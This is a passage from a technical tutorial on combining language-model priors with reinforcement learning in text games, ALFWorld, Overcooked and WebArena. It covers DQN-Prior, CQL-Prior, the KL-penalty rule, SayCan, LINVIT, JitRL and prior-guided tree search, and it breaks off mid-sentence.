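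Beam search always returns the same list for the same text, so an agent that reaches the living room in this way will never have the needed command on its list at that moment, however many games it plays. The command may appear if the agent does something else in the room first, because the new turn changes the text and therefore the list.

### DQN-Prior and CQL-Prior

Yan and colleagues apply the same restriction in environments with at most 50 admissible actions. They name their method DQN-Prior after the deep Q-network (DQN), which is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network. At each step the agent does the following:

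1. It draws five actions from the frozen prior, using free text with mapping.
2. It picks one of the five with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/α), where the temperature α is 0.01 in ALFWorld and 0.1 in Overcooked.
3. It issues the command and stores what happened.
4. It regularly updates the Q-network on stored steps, with the restricted target.

At α = 0.01, a command whose Q-value is 0.05 higher than another's is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely to be chosen, so the agent soon settles on the candidate with the highest estimated Q-value. Yan and colleagues prove that as the number of draws grows, this rule approaches the policy that maximizes expected Q-value minus a KL penalty for diverging from the prior.

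Drawing at random gives coverage a simple formula. If the prior gives the needed action probability *p*, and the *k* draws are independent, the action is in the candidate set with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Probability *p* of the needed action | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

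Taking more draws quickly raises the chance of sampling an action that the model considers moderately likely, but it helps little if the model considers the action very unlikely. At *p* = 0.01, the agent would need about 300 draws for a 95% chance of sampling the action, when it could try all 50 legal actions instead.

The formula also corrects the estimate of a 10,000-fold gain. Before any learning, all Q-values are about equal, and picking one of *k* draws at random is the same as drawing once from the prior. The agent therefore takes the needed action with probability *p*, whatever *k* is. With *p* = 0.3 at each of four steps, it succeeds once in about 120 attempts, which is better than 1 in 625. With *p* = 0.01, it takes the needed action half as often as an agent that chooses uniformly among 50 actions. A larger *k* helps once the agent has learned something, because the Q-network can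 then pick out a good action whenever it is among the draws.

### Fixed or resampled candidates

A program can draw the candidate actions once for each observation and store them, or draw new ones at every visit. If each of five draws has probability *p* = 0.3 of producing the needed action, a stored set lacks it in 17% of situations, and the agent can never take it there. A task with four such steps is impossible for the agent 52% of the time. With new draws, the action is also missing on 17% of visits, but it eventually appears. Even an action with *p* = 0.01 appears on about one visit in 20.

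New draws make the targets vary, though. Suppose that "down" earns 25 points in the living room, that the agent gets one chance to type it and that every other command there earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, ordinary Q-learning values the preceding "open trap" at 22.5. If "down" has a prior probability of 0.3, the target for "open trap" is 22.5 when the five draws include "down" and 0 otherwise, for an average of 18.7. At a probability of 0.01, the average is 1.1. With a stored set that lacks "down", the target is always 0, even if a recorded game includes a player going down and collecting the points.

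*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) analyzes what such an agent learns. The paper studies robot control from recorded data, but the mathematics applies to any distribution that can be sampled. If the update takes its maximum over *N* fresh draws from the prior, the Q-values converge to those of the policy that draws *N* actions and takes the best. With *N* = 1, this policy follows the prior. As *N* grows, the values never fall, and they approach those of the best policy that uses only actions to which the prior gives some probability. A low Q-value in DQN-Prior can therefore mean either that the situation offers little reward or that the model rarely proposes the command that would earn it.

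They also bound the loss. Let Δ(*s*, *N*) be the value of the best action in state *s* minus the average value of the best among *N* draws. Then

$$\max_{s,a}\,\lvert Q^N - Q^*\rvert \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \Delta(s,N)$$

where *Q*\* belongs to the best policy within the prior's reach and *Q^N* to the one with *N* draws. If one action in a state is better than all the others by an amount *d*, then Δ = (1 − *p*)^N *d*. For γ = 0.9, five draws and *p* = 0.3 in the worst state, the bound is 1.5*d*. For *p* = 0.01 it is 8.6*d*, close to the 9*d* that applies if the action never appears. Because the bound depends on the worst state, a prior that is good almost everywhere can still have a poor guarantee.

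A small *N* also reduces overestimation, because taking a maximum over uncertain estimates favors those that are too high by accident. If 50 worthless commands have value estimates with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1, the largest estimate averages about 0.22. With only five such commands it averages about 0.12, which roughly halves the overestimate passed back to earlier states.

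Yan and colleagues compared storing the candidate actions with resampling them in the tomato task of Overcooked. Storing them cut the queries to the language model from 2,933 to 434 and the training time from 31 minutes to 14, and the agent learned better. They attribute the better learning to avoiding the extra uncertainty that frequent queries introduce. The result fits the varying-targets explanation, but it comes from a short task with at most eight actions, for which the model's proposals were already reliable. In a game that requires an unlikely command, an agent whose stored set lacks that command would never get past the point where it is needed.

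### Learning from play

Yan and colleagues trained DQN-Prior on 28 pick-and-place tasks in ALFWorld for 1,000 games. They compared it with a plain DQN, which has the same Q-network but chooses among all admissible actions, and with GFlan, Carta and colleagues' method for training a small language model on the rewards. Both of these methods made little progress because they almost never reached the single reward at the end of a task. DQN-Prior solved 62% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the language model alone.

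DQN-Prior also learned faster in tasks with few actions. Besides Overcooked, Yan and colleagues used Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent has to reach a goal without falling through a hole in the ice. It has four actions, so drawing five proposals from the model narrows the choice only if the model never names some moves. But the prompt states where each move leads and whether that cell is frozen, so a model can avoid the holes using the prompt alone, while the plain DQN has to learn where they are by falling in.

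Another test on the tomato task separates the effect of the model's proposals from the effect of its text understanding. Yan and colleagues replaced BERT, the Q-network's text encoder, with the Qwen model that DQN-Prior uses for its proposals, and let this DQN choose among all actions. It learned faster than the DQN with BERT but more slowly than DQN-Prior, and took 75 minutes to train instead of 14. Even with a good encoder, the agent has to learn from scratch which actions are valuable, while a list of proposals directly removes some of the bad ones.

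The restriction also helps learners that don't use Q-values. When Yan and colleagues let GFlan's policy choose only among the proposed actions, it learned the tomato task faster than when it chose among all actions. In *Language Guided Exploration for RL Agents in Text Environments*, Golchha, Yerawar and colleagues (2024) used a pretrained language model to guide an explorer's decisions in ScienceWorld, and the pair clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning.

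### Learning from recorded games

CQL-Prior is the version for an agent that can only learn from recordings. It builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deals with a problem of such data: the agent can't test a command that looks good, so an overestimate is never exposed. CQL adds a penalty that lowers the Q-values of the available actions and raises that of the recorded one. CQL-Prior applies the penalty only to the five candidates:

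$$L = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\!\sum_{a' \in C(s)}\!\! e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here *a* is the recorded action and *y* is the restricted target. In ordinary CQL, the sum and the maximum in *y* run over all actions.

If the recorded action is never among the candidates, the penalty keeps pushing up the action's estimated value, and only the squared error limits the rise. With β = 5, as in the experiments, the two balance when the estimate is 5 above its target, even though the best possible total reward in these tasks is about 1.4. This error is harmless in that state, because the agent can't choose the action there, but it may affect similar states, because a single network estimates all the values.

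CQL-Prior learned well from little data. On the pick-and-place tasks, with 6,572 recorded steps, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.03 for plain CQL and 0.31 for behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. Yan and colleagues varied the amount of data for the salad task in Overcooked. The agent earns 0.2 for chopping each of the two ingredients and 1 for serving the salad, minus a small penalty per step. Dashes mark combinations for which they report no result.

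| Recorded steps | DQN | CQL | DQN-Prior | CQL-Prior | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,186 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| 3,892 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 7,571 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – | – | 0.78 |
| 11,939 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – | – | 0.53 |
| 23,869 | 0.32 | 1.33 | – | 1.31 | 0.74 |

A score of 0.32 means that the agent chops the vegetables but never serves them. Plain CQL was still at that score with about 12,000 examples, while CQL-Prior served the salad in many games with about 1,000. Yan and colleagues conclude that the prior cuts the required data by at least 90%.

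This holds for learning to serve the salad at all, but not necessarily for learning to do it reliably. If a failed game scores 0.32 and a good one 1.33, CQL-Prior's 1.01 corresponds to success in about two games out of three. With 24,000 examples, plain CQL scored 1.33 and CQL-Prior scored 1.31, its best result. CQL-Prior therefore needed between 4,000 and 24,000 examples to reach that level, and the two missing cells in the table would show how much less data it needed than plain CQL. The table also doesn't give the spread between runs, but DQN-Prior's drop from 0.98 to 0.81 with three times the data suggests that it is considerable.

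This gain probably comes from the model leaving out commands that are legal but pointless, such as "serve nothing" and "chop nothing", which are both legal at the start of the related tomato task. The gain can't come from a better chance of finding a successful sequence of actions by luck, because an agent that learns from recordings doesn't explore.

### Loosening the restriction

If the main danger is that the list omits an action, one remedy is to improve the list during play. Vaithilingam Sudhakar and colleagues regularly retrained CALM's language model on the agent's own games. When they trained it mostly on moves that had raised the score or taken the agent to a new place, the average score on their ten games rose from 20.1% to 24.0%. They also report an average improvement of about 53%, but that is the mean of the games' separate percentage gains, including a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 points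 out of 25 in *Dragon*.

Most of the gain depended on selecting the right moves. Training on all moves gave 19.1%, and three methods that used only rewards or advantages gave between 20.6% and 20.9%. The successful selection needed oracle information, the agent's true location read from the game's internals. The updates still reduced the need for human transcripts. With a tenth of the transcripts, the retrained model's agent scored 21.8%, more than the original model's agent did with all the transcripts.

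Another remedy is to make the list optional. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) criticize existing methods for either forcing the agent to follow the model's suggestions or building them into the reward. They add the suggestion to the agent's observation and leave all actions available, so that the agent can learn when to ignore it. In three BabyAI environments, their agents reached a given level of performance up to nine times faster than agents without suggestions, and the benefit grew with task difficulty. The agent can still find commands the model leaves out, but it doesn't get the smaller search space that makes a candidate set so effective at the start.

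Recent work on Jericho often avoids the problem by giving the agent the valid actions. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) does this when comparing learning, tree-search and language-model agents. *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* does it too, and its agent averages 23.2% on the ten games where CALM's published scores average 12.6%. The gap reflects both a better learner and an easier problem, and each of the new scores comes from a single run. On *Zork I*, the new agent scored 25.0, below the 30.4 that CALM's agent reached without being given the valid actions.

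## Weighing the model's probabilities against learned values

When an agent uses the language model's probabilities only to build a candidate set, it chooses among the commands in that set by Q-value alone. An agent can instead weigh the probabilities against the Q-values, so that an unlikely command needs a higher Q-value before the agent prefers it. Most methods that do this use the same formula or a close variant of it.

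### The KL penalty and its solution

Take a single situation in which each command *a* has a prior *p*(*a*) and a Q-value *Q*(*a*). The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected Q-value. The second is the KL divergence of the policy from the prior, and the prior strength α sets how much each unit of divergence costs. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a Lagrange multiplier μ. Setting the derivative for each π(*a*) to zero gives

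$$Q(a) - \alpha\,\big[\log\pi(a) - \log p(a) + 1\big] + \mu = 0$$

so log π(*a*) equals log *p*(*a*) + *Q*(*a*)/α plus a constant that is the same for every command. Exponentiating both sides gives the standard rule:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} p(a')\,e^{Q(a')/\alpha}$$

Substituting the rule back into the objective gives *J*(π) = α log *Z* − α KL(π‖π\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so only π\* maximizes the objective.

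Adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the resulting probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division by *Z*, so advantages work as well as Q-values. In log form, the rule is a sum, so a program can add *Q*/α to the language model's log-probabilities without changing the model itself.

### What it takes to overturn a prior

Suppose the prior gives three commands probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and only the third leads to a reward, so their Q-values are 0, 0 and 1. At α = 1, the third command has a weight of 0.01 × e ≈ 0.027 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.99, so the agent chooses the third 2.7% of the time. At α = 0.2, the third command's weight is 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48, and the agent chooses it 60% of the time.

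| α | The model's favourite (prior 0.90) | The right command (prior 0.01) | Value of the situation, α log *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 2.7% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 6.9% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 36.4% | 60.0% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.54 |

In general, command *a* becomes more likely than command *b* when

$$\frac{Q(a)-Q(b)}{\alpha} > \log\frac{p(b)}{p(a)}$$

Here the prior ratio is 90 and its natural logarithm is 4.5, so a Q-value gap of 1 outweighs the prior only if α is below 0.22.

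The condition depends on the gap in Q-values, so the same α can give the prior a strong influence in one environment and a negligible one in another. Going down to the cellar in *Zork I* earns 25 points, which at α = 1 multiplies a command's weight by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. In ALFWorld the only reward is 1, and the gaps are often far smaller than 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent is 20 steps from the goal, the right command has a value of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122, and a harmless wasted move has a value of 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109. For this gap of 0.012 to outweigh a prior that favors the wasted move by 90 to 1, α has to be below 0.003.

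The penalty also accumulates over a game. Suppose a task needs four commands in a row, each with a prior of 0.01, and any other command ends the game with no reward. The prior alone completes the task once in 100 million games. If the penalty applies at every step and there is no discounting, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/α). At α = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so the agent succeeds in about 0.02% of games, although the same α gave 99.6% for a single command. An agent that learns ordinary Q-values and uses the prior only when it picks a command would succeed 98% of the time. The agent trained with the penalty does worse because its values include later penalties. Being one command from success is worth only 0.54 to it (last column of the table), so it has little incentive to reach that point, and the incentive is even weaker two or three commands earlier.

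A command with a prior of exactly 0 keeps a probability of 0 whatever its Q-value, because the formula multiplies by the prior. A prior estimated from five samples assigns 0 to every command the model didn't write. One remedy is to average the prior with a uniform distribution. With a weight of 0.9 on the language model and 50 commands, every command has a prior of at least 0.002, and a Q-value lead of about 6α is enough to outweigh any difference in priors.

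### The Bayesian reading

The rule has the form of Bayes' theorem, in which the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a normalising constant. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, makes this precise by giving each step a binary variable for whether the step was optimal. He sets the probability that a step was optimal to the exponential of its reward, then conditions on every step being optimal. The resulting probability of an action is proportional to its prior times the exponential of a Q-value.

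Levine uses a uniform prior for simplicity and notes that any other prior can be included in the reward. In the example above, this adds α log *p* to each command's Q-value. At α = 0.2, the right command scores 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, slightly higher than the favourite at −0.02.

The Bayesian version needs a correction in games that involve chance. Suppose a command earns 10 points once in 100 tries and nothing otherwise. Conditioning on success also makes the lucky outcome more likely, so at α = 1 the command gets a value of log(0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰) ≈ 5.4, although it earns 0.1 points on average. Levine avoids this overconfidence by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change, an approximation known as variational inference. Yan and colleagues derive their KL penalty the same way, with the language model as the prior.

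Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning a language model on human preferences in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The pretrained model is the prior, a whole text takes the place of an action, and their β is the α used here. They argue that the KL penalty is essential because without it the optimal model would produce only the single highest-scoring text. A game agent doesn't need to vary its output in this way, because if "echo" is the right command in a noisy room, the agent should always type it.

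The analogy to Bayesian inference is also limited because the likelihood here depends on the size of the Q-value, not on how many games support it. In ordinary Bayesian inference, more data sharpens the posterior and reduces the influence of the prior. With the Q-values above and α = 0.2, an agent still picks the right command only 60% of the time, even after confirming those values a thousand times. For experience to override the prior completely, a designer has to lower α as evidence accumulates.

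### Sampling the prior instead of computing it

The rule needs a prior probability for every command, which a method that only samples text can't provide. DQN-Prior needs only samples, and Yan and colleagues prove that it approaches the KL-penalised policy as the number of draws *k* grows. Their proof uses the fact that, among many draws, a command with prior *p* appears about *kp* times. Each copy has weight e^(*Q*/α), so the command's total share of the probability is proportional to *p* e^(*Q*/α).

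The proof requires keeping duplicate draws. If a program removes duplicates before the softmax, then with enough draws every command with a prior above 0 appears exactly once, and the prior probabilities have no further effect. In the example at α = 0.2, the right command would get a probability of 98.7% instead of 60%.

The five draws that Yan and colleagues use are also far from the limit. The next table gives the probability of the right command in the example, again at α = 0.2.

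| Draws *k* | 1 | 5 | 30 | 300 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right command | 1.0% | 4.8% | 22% | 54% | 60% |

Lowering α hardly helps when *k* is small. At α = 0.01, the value Yan and colleagues use in ALFWorld, the limiting policy picks the right command practically every time. An agent with five draws picks it at most 4.9% of the time, because that is the chance that the command is among the five. In DQN-Prior, how far the agent can depart from the prior therefore depends mostly on *k*.

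### SayCan

The practice of multiplying a language model's probability by a value estimate goes back to SayCan, a system for controlling a mobile robot in a real kitchen, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022). The robot has a set of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple", each with its own learned value function. In training, a skill receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so without discounting its value is the probability that it will succeed from the robot's current position.

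For a request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?", SayCan scores every skill description with the language model, multiplies each score by the skill's value and executes the skill with the highest product. Suppose the model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but no sponge is in view, so the values are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 tasks and found that using the values nearly doubled performance compared with the language model alone.

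SayCan multiplies the language model's probability by the value itself, so a skill that can't succeed scores 0 however high its probability. The KL rule multiplies by the exponential of the value, which is never 0. SayCan's values measure whether the robot can carry out a skill, and only the language model's probabilities reflect whether the skill helps with the request. If the model gives a high probability to a feasible but useless skill, more experience with the skills won't correct the error, but a Q-value for the whole task can.

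### GFlan-Prior

Yan and colleagues also put the KL penalty into the training of a policy. Their GFlan-Prior builds on GFlan, which fine-tunes the small language model Flan-T5 in the manner of Carta and colleagues' GLAM. The training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage but limits how far each update can move the policy. GFlan-Prior adds the penalty

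$$-\,\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot|s)\big]$$

where π_θ is the policy in training and *p̂* is the distribution of five samples from the larger, frozen Qwen model.

Before the policy has earned any reward, all advantages are close to 0, so the penalty drives most of the policy's updates and the small model learns to imitate the large one. In ALFWorld, GFlan-Prior did far better than GFlan and performed about as well as DQN-Prior. Five samples also worked better than one, probably because a single sample puts the entire prior on one command, which is often wrong.

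The policy gives at least a little probability to every command outside the five samples, where the prior is 0, so the KL divergence as written is infinite. The program must handle these commands differently, but Yan and colleagues don't explain how. If it replaces each 0 with a small number such as one in a million, each unit of probability outside the samples adds about 14α to the penalty, which nearly rules out commands that the model didn't name. If it instead sums only over the sampled commands, the penalty is lowest when the policy puts 63% of its probability on other commands, so it would push the policy away from the prior's proposals.

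Yan and colleagues found GFlan-Prior more sensitive to α than DQN-Prior, probably because α has a different role in each method. In DQN-Prior, α only sets how greedily the agent chooses among the proposed actions, which limit the agent at any α. In GFlan-Prior, α sets how much the prior influences the agent. If α is too small, the method reduces to GFlan, and if it is too large, the agent copies a language model that loses most games on its own.

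### Value iteration with a penalty

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, use the penalty in a method that learns values. Their algorithm LINVIT (Language-INtegrated Value Iteration) repeats these steps:

1. It estimates how the environment responds to each action by counting what has happened so far.
2. It computes an optimistic and a pessimistic Q-value for each action. They differ most where the agent has little experience.
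3. It works backwards from the end of the game, valuing each situation by the best trade-off between Q-value and KL penalty, which is α log *Z* with their λ in place of α.
4. In a game of *H* steps, it follows the resulting policy with probability 1 − 1/*H* at each step, and otherwise takes the action whose two Q-values are furthest apart.

Zhang and colleagues state that the number of games LINVIT needs is proportional to the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the prior. The formula in their theorem leaves that divergence out, but an intermediate result in their proof supplies it. With *S* states, *A* actions, a divergence of at most *D* and a tolerated loss of ε, the number of games is of the order of

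$$T \;\sim\; \frac{D\,H^6 S A^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic terms. If the optimal policy always takes one particular action, *D* is the sum of −log *p* over the actions it takes. In a 20-step task, a prior that gives each right action a probability of 0.5 has *D* ≈ 14, while a uniform choice among 50 actions has *D* ≈ 78. The better prior lowers the bound by a factor of 5.6. A single right action with a prior of 0 makes *D* infinite, and the guarantee disappears.

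The bound shows how the prior's quality should matter, but it can't predict how many games an agent will need. With 20 steps and 50 actions, *H*⁶*A*⁴ is 4 × 10¹⁴, even before multiplying by the number of states.

The experiments use a simplified algorithm, SLINVIT, which learns no Q-values and uses little of this theory. The language model proposes *k* next actions, the program tries sequences of them in copies of the environment, and the agent executes the sequence with the highest score. The score is an estimated value plus λ times the sum of the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues dropped the logarithm for stability, which makes the prior much weaker. In the three-command example, this score favors the right command for any λ up to 1.1, whereas the KL rule favors it only for α below 0.22. A prior of 0 lowers a command's score by at most λ.

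In ALFWorld, SLINVIT completed 97% of 134 tasks with GPT-3. Reflexion, which has the model write notes about its failures and try again, completed 93%, and ReAct, which has the model reason before each action, completed 62%. Much of SLINVIT's advantage may come from its value estimates, which give the agent a signal for partial progress that ALFWorld itself doesn't provide. The language model writes a short Python function for each type of task, and a person checks it once. The function returns the share of the goal's conditions that the agent has met, so holding the right object counts as half of a "put" task.

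In InterCode, where the agent writes database queries or shell commands, SLINVIT estimates values by having the model continue the task from each situation. It solved 71% of the database tasks, compared with 59% for ReAct, and 61% of the shell tasks, compared with 47% for a baseline that simply tries again. When every method could use at most 30 samples per task, the shell-task scores were closer, at 54% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues report no run with λ set to 0, so it is unclear how much the prior term contributes. The results mainly support searching among a model's proposals with a good value estimate.

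### JitRL

Li, Lin and colleagues' Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning (JitRL) applies the KL rule with no training at all. The language model stays frozen, and instead of a Q-network the agent keeps a memory of past games. Li and colleagues write the rule as

$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta\,\hat A(s,a)$$

where *z* is the model's score for the action, *Â* is an advantage estimated from memory, and β is 1/α.

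After each game, a language model evaluator reads the whole record and gives each action a reward, taking into account its later consequences. The program computes discounted returns from these rewards and stores each step as a state, an action and a return. For Jericho, the state is a summary of the objects in view, the progress so far and the route taken. For websites, it is mainly the type of page, with product names and numbers removed so that similar pages match.

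When the agent reaches a new situation, it does the following:

1. It retrieves up to ten similar situations from memory.
2. It estimates the value of the situation as the average return of those memories, and the Q-value of an action as the average over the memories in which the agent took that action.
3. For an action without such memories, it sometimes uses the average plus a bonus that shrinks as the number of retrieved memories grows, and otherwise uses 0. It uses the bonus 65% of the time in Jericho and 5% on websites.
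4. It subtracts the average from each Q-value to get the advantages, and divides them by the largest absolute advantage, so that they all lie between −1 and 1.
5. It adds β times the advantage to each action's score and samples an action from the softmax.

In the noisy room in *Zork I*, the model scores "take platinum bar" at 0.92 and "echo" at 0.30. Suppose the agent retrieves seven memories of trying to take the bar, each with a return of −1, and three of "echo", each with a return of 4. The average return is 0.5, so the advantages are −1.5 and 3.5. Dividing both by 3.5 gives −0.43 and 1. Multiplying these by β = 1.2 and adding them to the model's scores gives 0.41 and 1.50, almost exactly the scores Li and colleagues report for this room. If these were the only two options, the probability of "echo" would rise from 35% to 75%.

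Dividing by the largest advantage limits how far memory can correct the model's probabilities. After the division, two advantages differ by at most 2, so memory can overturn a prior ratio of at most e^(2β). Li and colleagues don't list β among their settings, but the largest change in their printed examples is about 1.2, which would put the limit at a ratio of about 11. That is enough for stated confidences, but if a model's log-probabilities favour the wrong action by 90 to 1, the agent would keep preferring that action however many games it remembers. The division also discards the size of the rewards, so returns of 1.00 and 1.01 can shift the scores as much as returns of 0 and 25.

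Adding remembered actions to the model's proposals helps when the model proposes a command in one visit and omits it in the next, but not when the model never proposes the command. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### JitRL on Jericho

Li and colleagues ran each agent for 50 consecutive games of at most 60 moves, and required JitRL to choose from the game's list of valid actions. The table gives the average score over the 50 games. The agents use Gemini 2.5 Flash, except for GRPO, which trains the model's parameters on rewards and here uses the open model Qwen3-32B.

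| Agent | *Library* | *Zork I* | *Zork III* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without learning | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Past games pasted into the prompt | 13.2 | 22.9 | 1.0 |
| Reflexion | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| EvoTest, which rewrites its own prompt and settings | 21.5 | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| JitRL | 25.9 | 53.0 | 3.1 |

The first row shows that anything the model has memorized about *Zork I* earns few points by itself. JitRL added more than 40 points in at most 3,000 moves. CALM's agent, which had a much weaker model and no list of valid actions, needed a million moves to reach 30.4 points.

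GRPO's low scores partly reflect its settings. With Qwen3-32B for both methods, JitRL averaged 42.1 on *Zork I* and GRPO averaged 16.2. A search over GRPO's settings raised its score to 40.7, nearly matching JitRL, but this took 3,200 training games, compared with JitRL's 50.

Performance improved as the memory grew. In *Library*, the average score rose from 18 with fewer than 500 stored steps to 30 with more than 2,000, and retrieval never took longer than 47 milliseconds. Performance was best with 8 to 14 retrieved memories, because fewer gave noisy estimates and more included situations that weren't really similar.

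### JitRL on websites

WebArena is a set of working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service, where an agent follows instructions by clicking and typing. Li and colleagues gave each agent five attempts at every task. JitRL averaged 47.0% across all attempts and 51.4% on the last one, compared with 35.6% and 36.3% for the same model without learning. The best alternative, pasting past attempts into the prompt, reached 41.4% and 43.0%.

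Li and colleagues also tested the memories without the KL rule, by adding the same retrieved memories to the model's prompt as text and leaving its scores unchanged. On the shop's administration site, success rose from 39.5% without memories to 48.4% with this prompt and 52.3% with JitRL. On the forum, the corresponding rates were 39.6%, 54.6% and 57.6%. Most of the gain came from the retrieved memories, and the KL rule added three or four percentage points.

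A repeated task is an easy test because the agent can remember the solution. To test the agent on unseen tasks, Li and colleagues let it retrieve only memories of other tasks on the same websites.

| Site | Without learning | Best other method | JitRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 37.0% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 37.3% | 37.8% | 38.7% |
| Map | 31.2% | 34.9% | 35.8% |
| Forum | 36.4% | 52.7% | 55.0% |
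| Shopping | 23.4% | 31.8% | 37.0% |

Experience from other tasks clearly helped on three of the five sites, but JitRL's lead over the best alternative was small. Judging by the percentages, it led by one task each on the administration and map sites, two on GitLab, three on the forum and ten on the shopping site. When the agent was free to choose, it also drew most on other tasks' memories on the shopping site, where they made up 62% of what it retrieved. Shops have many pages of the same type, so an estimate from one product page applies to the next.

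Li and colleagues also claim that JitRL beats WebRL, which trains a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on web tasks with its own KL penalty. On 165 held-out tasks, JitRL scored 60.0% and WebRL 46.1%, but JitRL was using Gemini. When both used the same Llama model and neither learned during the test, WebRL won by 46.1% to 40.9%. The untrained model scored 12.7%, so JitRL's memory achieved most of WebRL's improvement for about $200, compared with about $9,900 to train WebRL.

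JitRL's estimates depend on the evaluator, which is itself a language model. If it attributes a lost game to the wrong move, the agent stores a misleading return and then avoids a good action in every similar situation. In *Zork I*, the evaluator can check its judgments against the score. Many web tasks have no such signal before the end, and an evaluator that makes the same errors as the acting model may reward the mistakes that memory is supposed to correct.

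## The prior inside tree search

JitRL estimates a command's value from games it has already played. An agent that can copy the game, or predict how the game will respond, can instead try out commands before committing to one. The standard method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree whose nodes are situations and whose branches are commands. A language model's prior can steer the search towards the most plausible branches.

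### One simulation in four steps

A search consists of many simulations. Each one starts from the current situation, the root of the tree, and goes through four steps:

1. Selection: the program moves down the tree and at each node takes the command with the highest score.
2. Expansion: when it takes a command for the first time at some node, it adds the resulting situation to the tree as a new node.
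3. Rollout: it estimates the value of the new situation, for example by playing random commands for a fixed number of steps and adding up the discounted rewards.
4. Backpropagation: it goes back up the path, raises the visit count of each command on it by one and updates each command's average return.

When the search budget runs out, the agent issues the root command with the highest average return or the most visits. It then starts a new search from the resulting situation.

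The score in the selection step is the average return so far plus a bonus for commands that the search has rarely tried. The classic rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), uses

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where *N*(*s*) counts the visits to a situation, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has tried command *a* there, and *c* is the exploration constant. An untried command has an infinite bonus, so UCT tries every command once before it repeats any. *Zork I* offers about 16 valid commands per step. Covering every sequence of two commands takes 256 simulations, and covering every sequence of three takes 4,096.

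### How long an unlikely command waits

Predictor UCT, or pUCT, multiplies the bonus by a prior:

$$Q(s,a) + c\;p(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

DeepMind's Go and chess programs used this rule with a network that learned its prior from the results of earlier searches. A language model can supply the prior before any search has taken place.

Suppose the model gives its top-ranked command a prior of 0.6 and the command the agent needs a prior of 0.02. If all value estimates are equal, the needed command's score overtakes the top-ranked command's when 0.02 > 0.6/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of visits to the top-ranked command. The search therefore first tries the needed command after about 30 of those visits.

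The wait is much longer if the favorite already looks good. Suppose its average return is 0.5 and the untried command counts as 0. The needed command's bonus now has to make up the difference in value as well, which requires

$$0.02\sqrt{N} > 0.5 + \frac{0.6\sqrt{N}}{1+N}$$

if nearly all simulations go to the favorite. This first holds after about 680 simulations.

| Prior of the needed command | Visits to the favorite before the first try, equal values | Simulations before the first try, favorite worth 0.5 |
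|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 123 |
| 0.02 | 30 | 684 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 2,619 |

In the right-hand column, halving a small prior roughly quadruples the wait. A search with a budget of 100 simulations never tests a command with a prior of 0.02, so the agent issues the one the model ranks highest, just as it would have without searching. Even one try may not be enough, because a random rollout can easily miss a reward several commands ahead. If the first try finds nothing, the bonus halves, so the second try comes only after about 2,600 simulations.

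### A prior strength that falls during the search

Grill and colleagues (2020) connect pUCT to the KL-penalty rule in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They show that the shares of visits approximate the policy that maximizes expected Q-value minus a KL penalty for diverging from the prior. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) gives the prior strength after *N* simulations with |*A*| commands as

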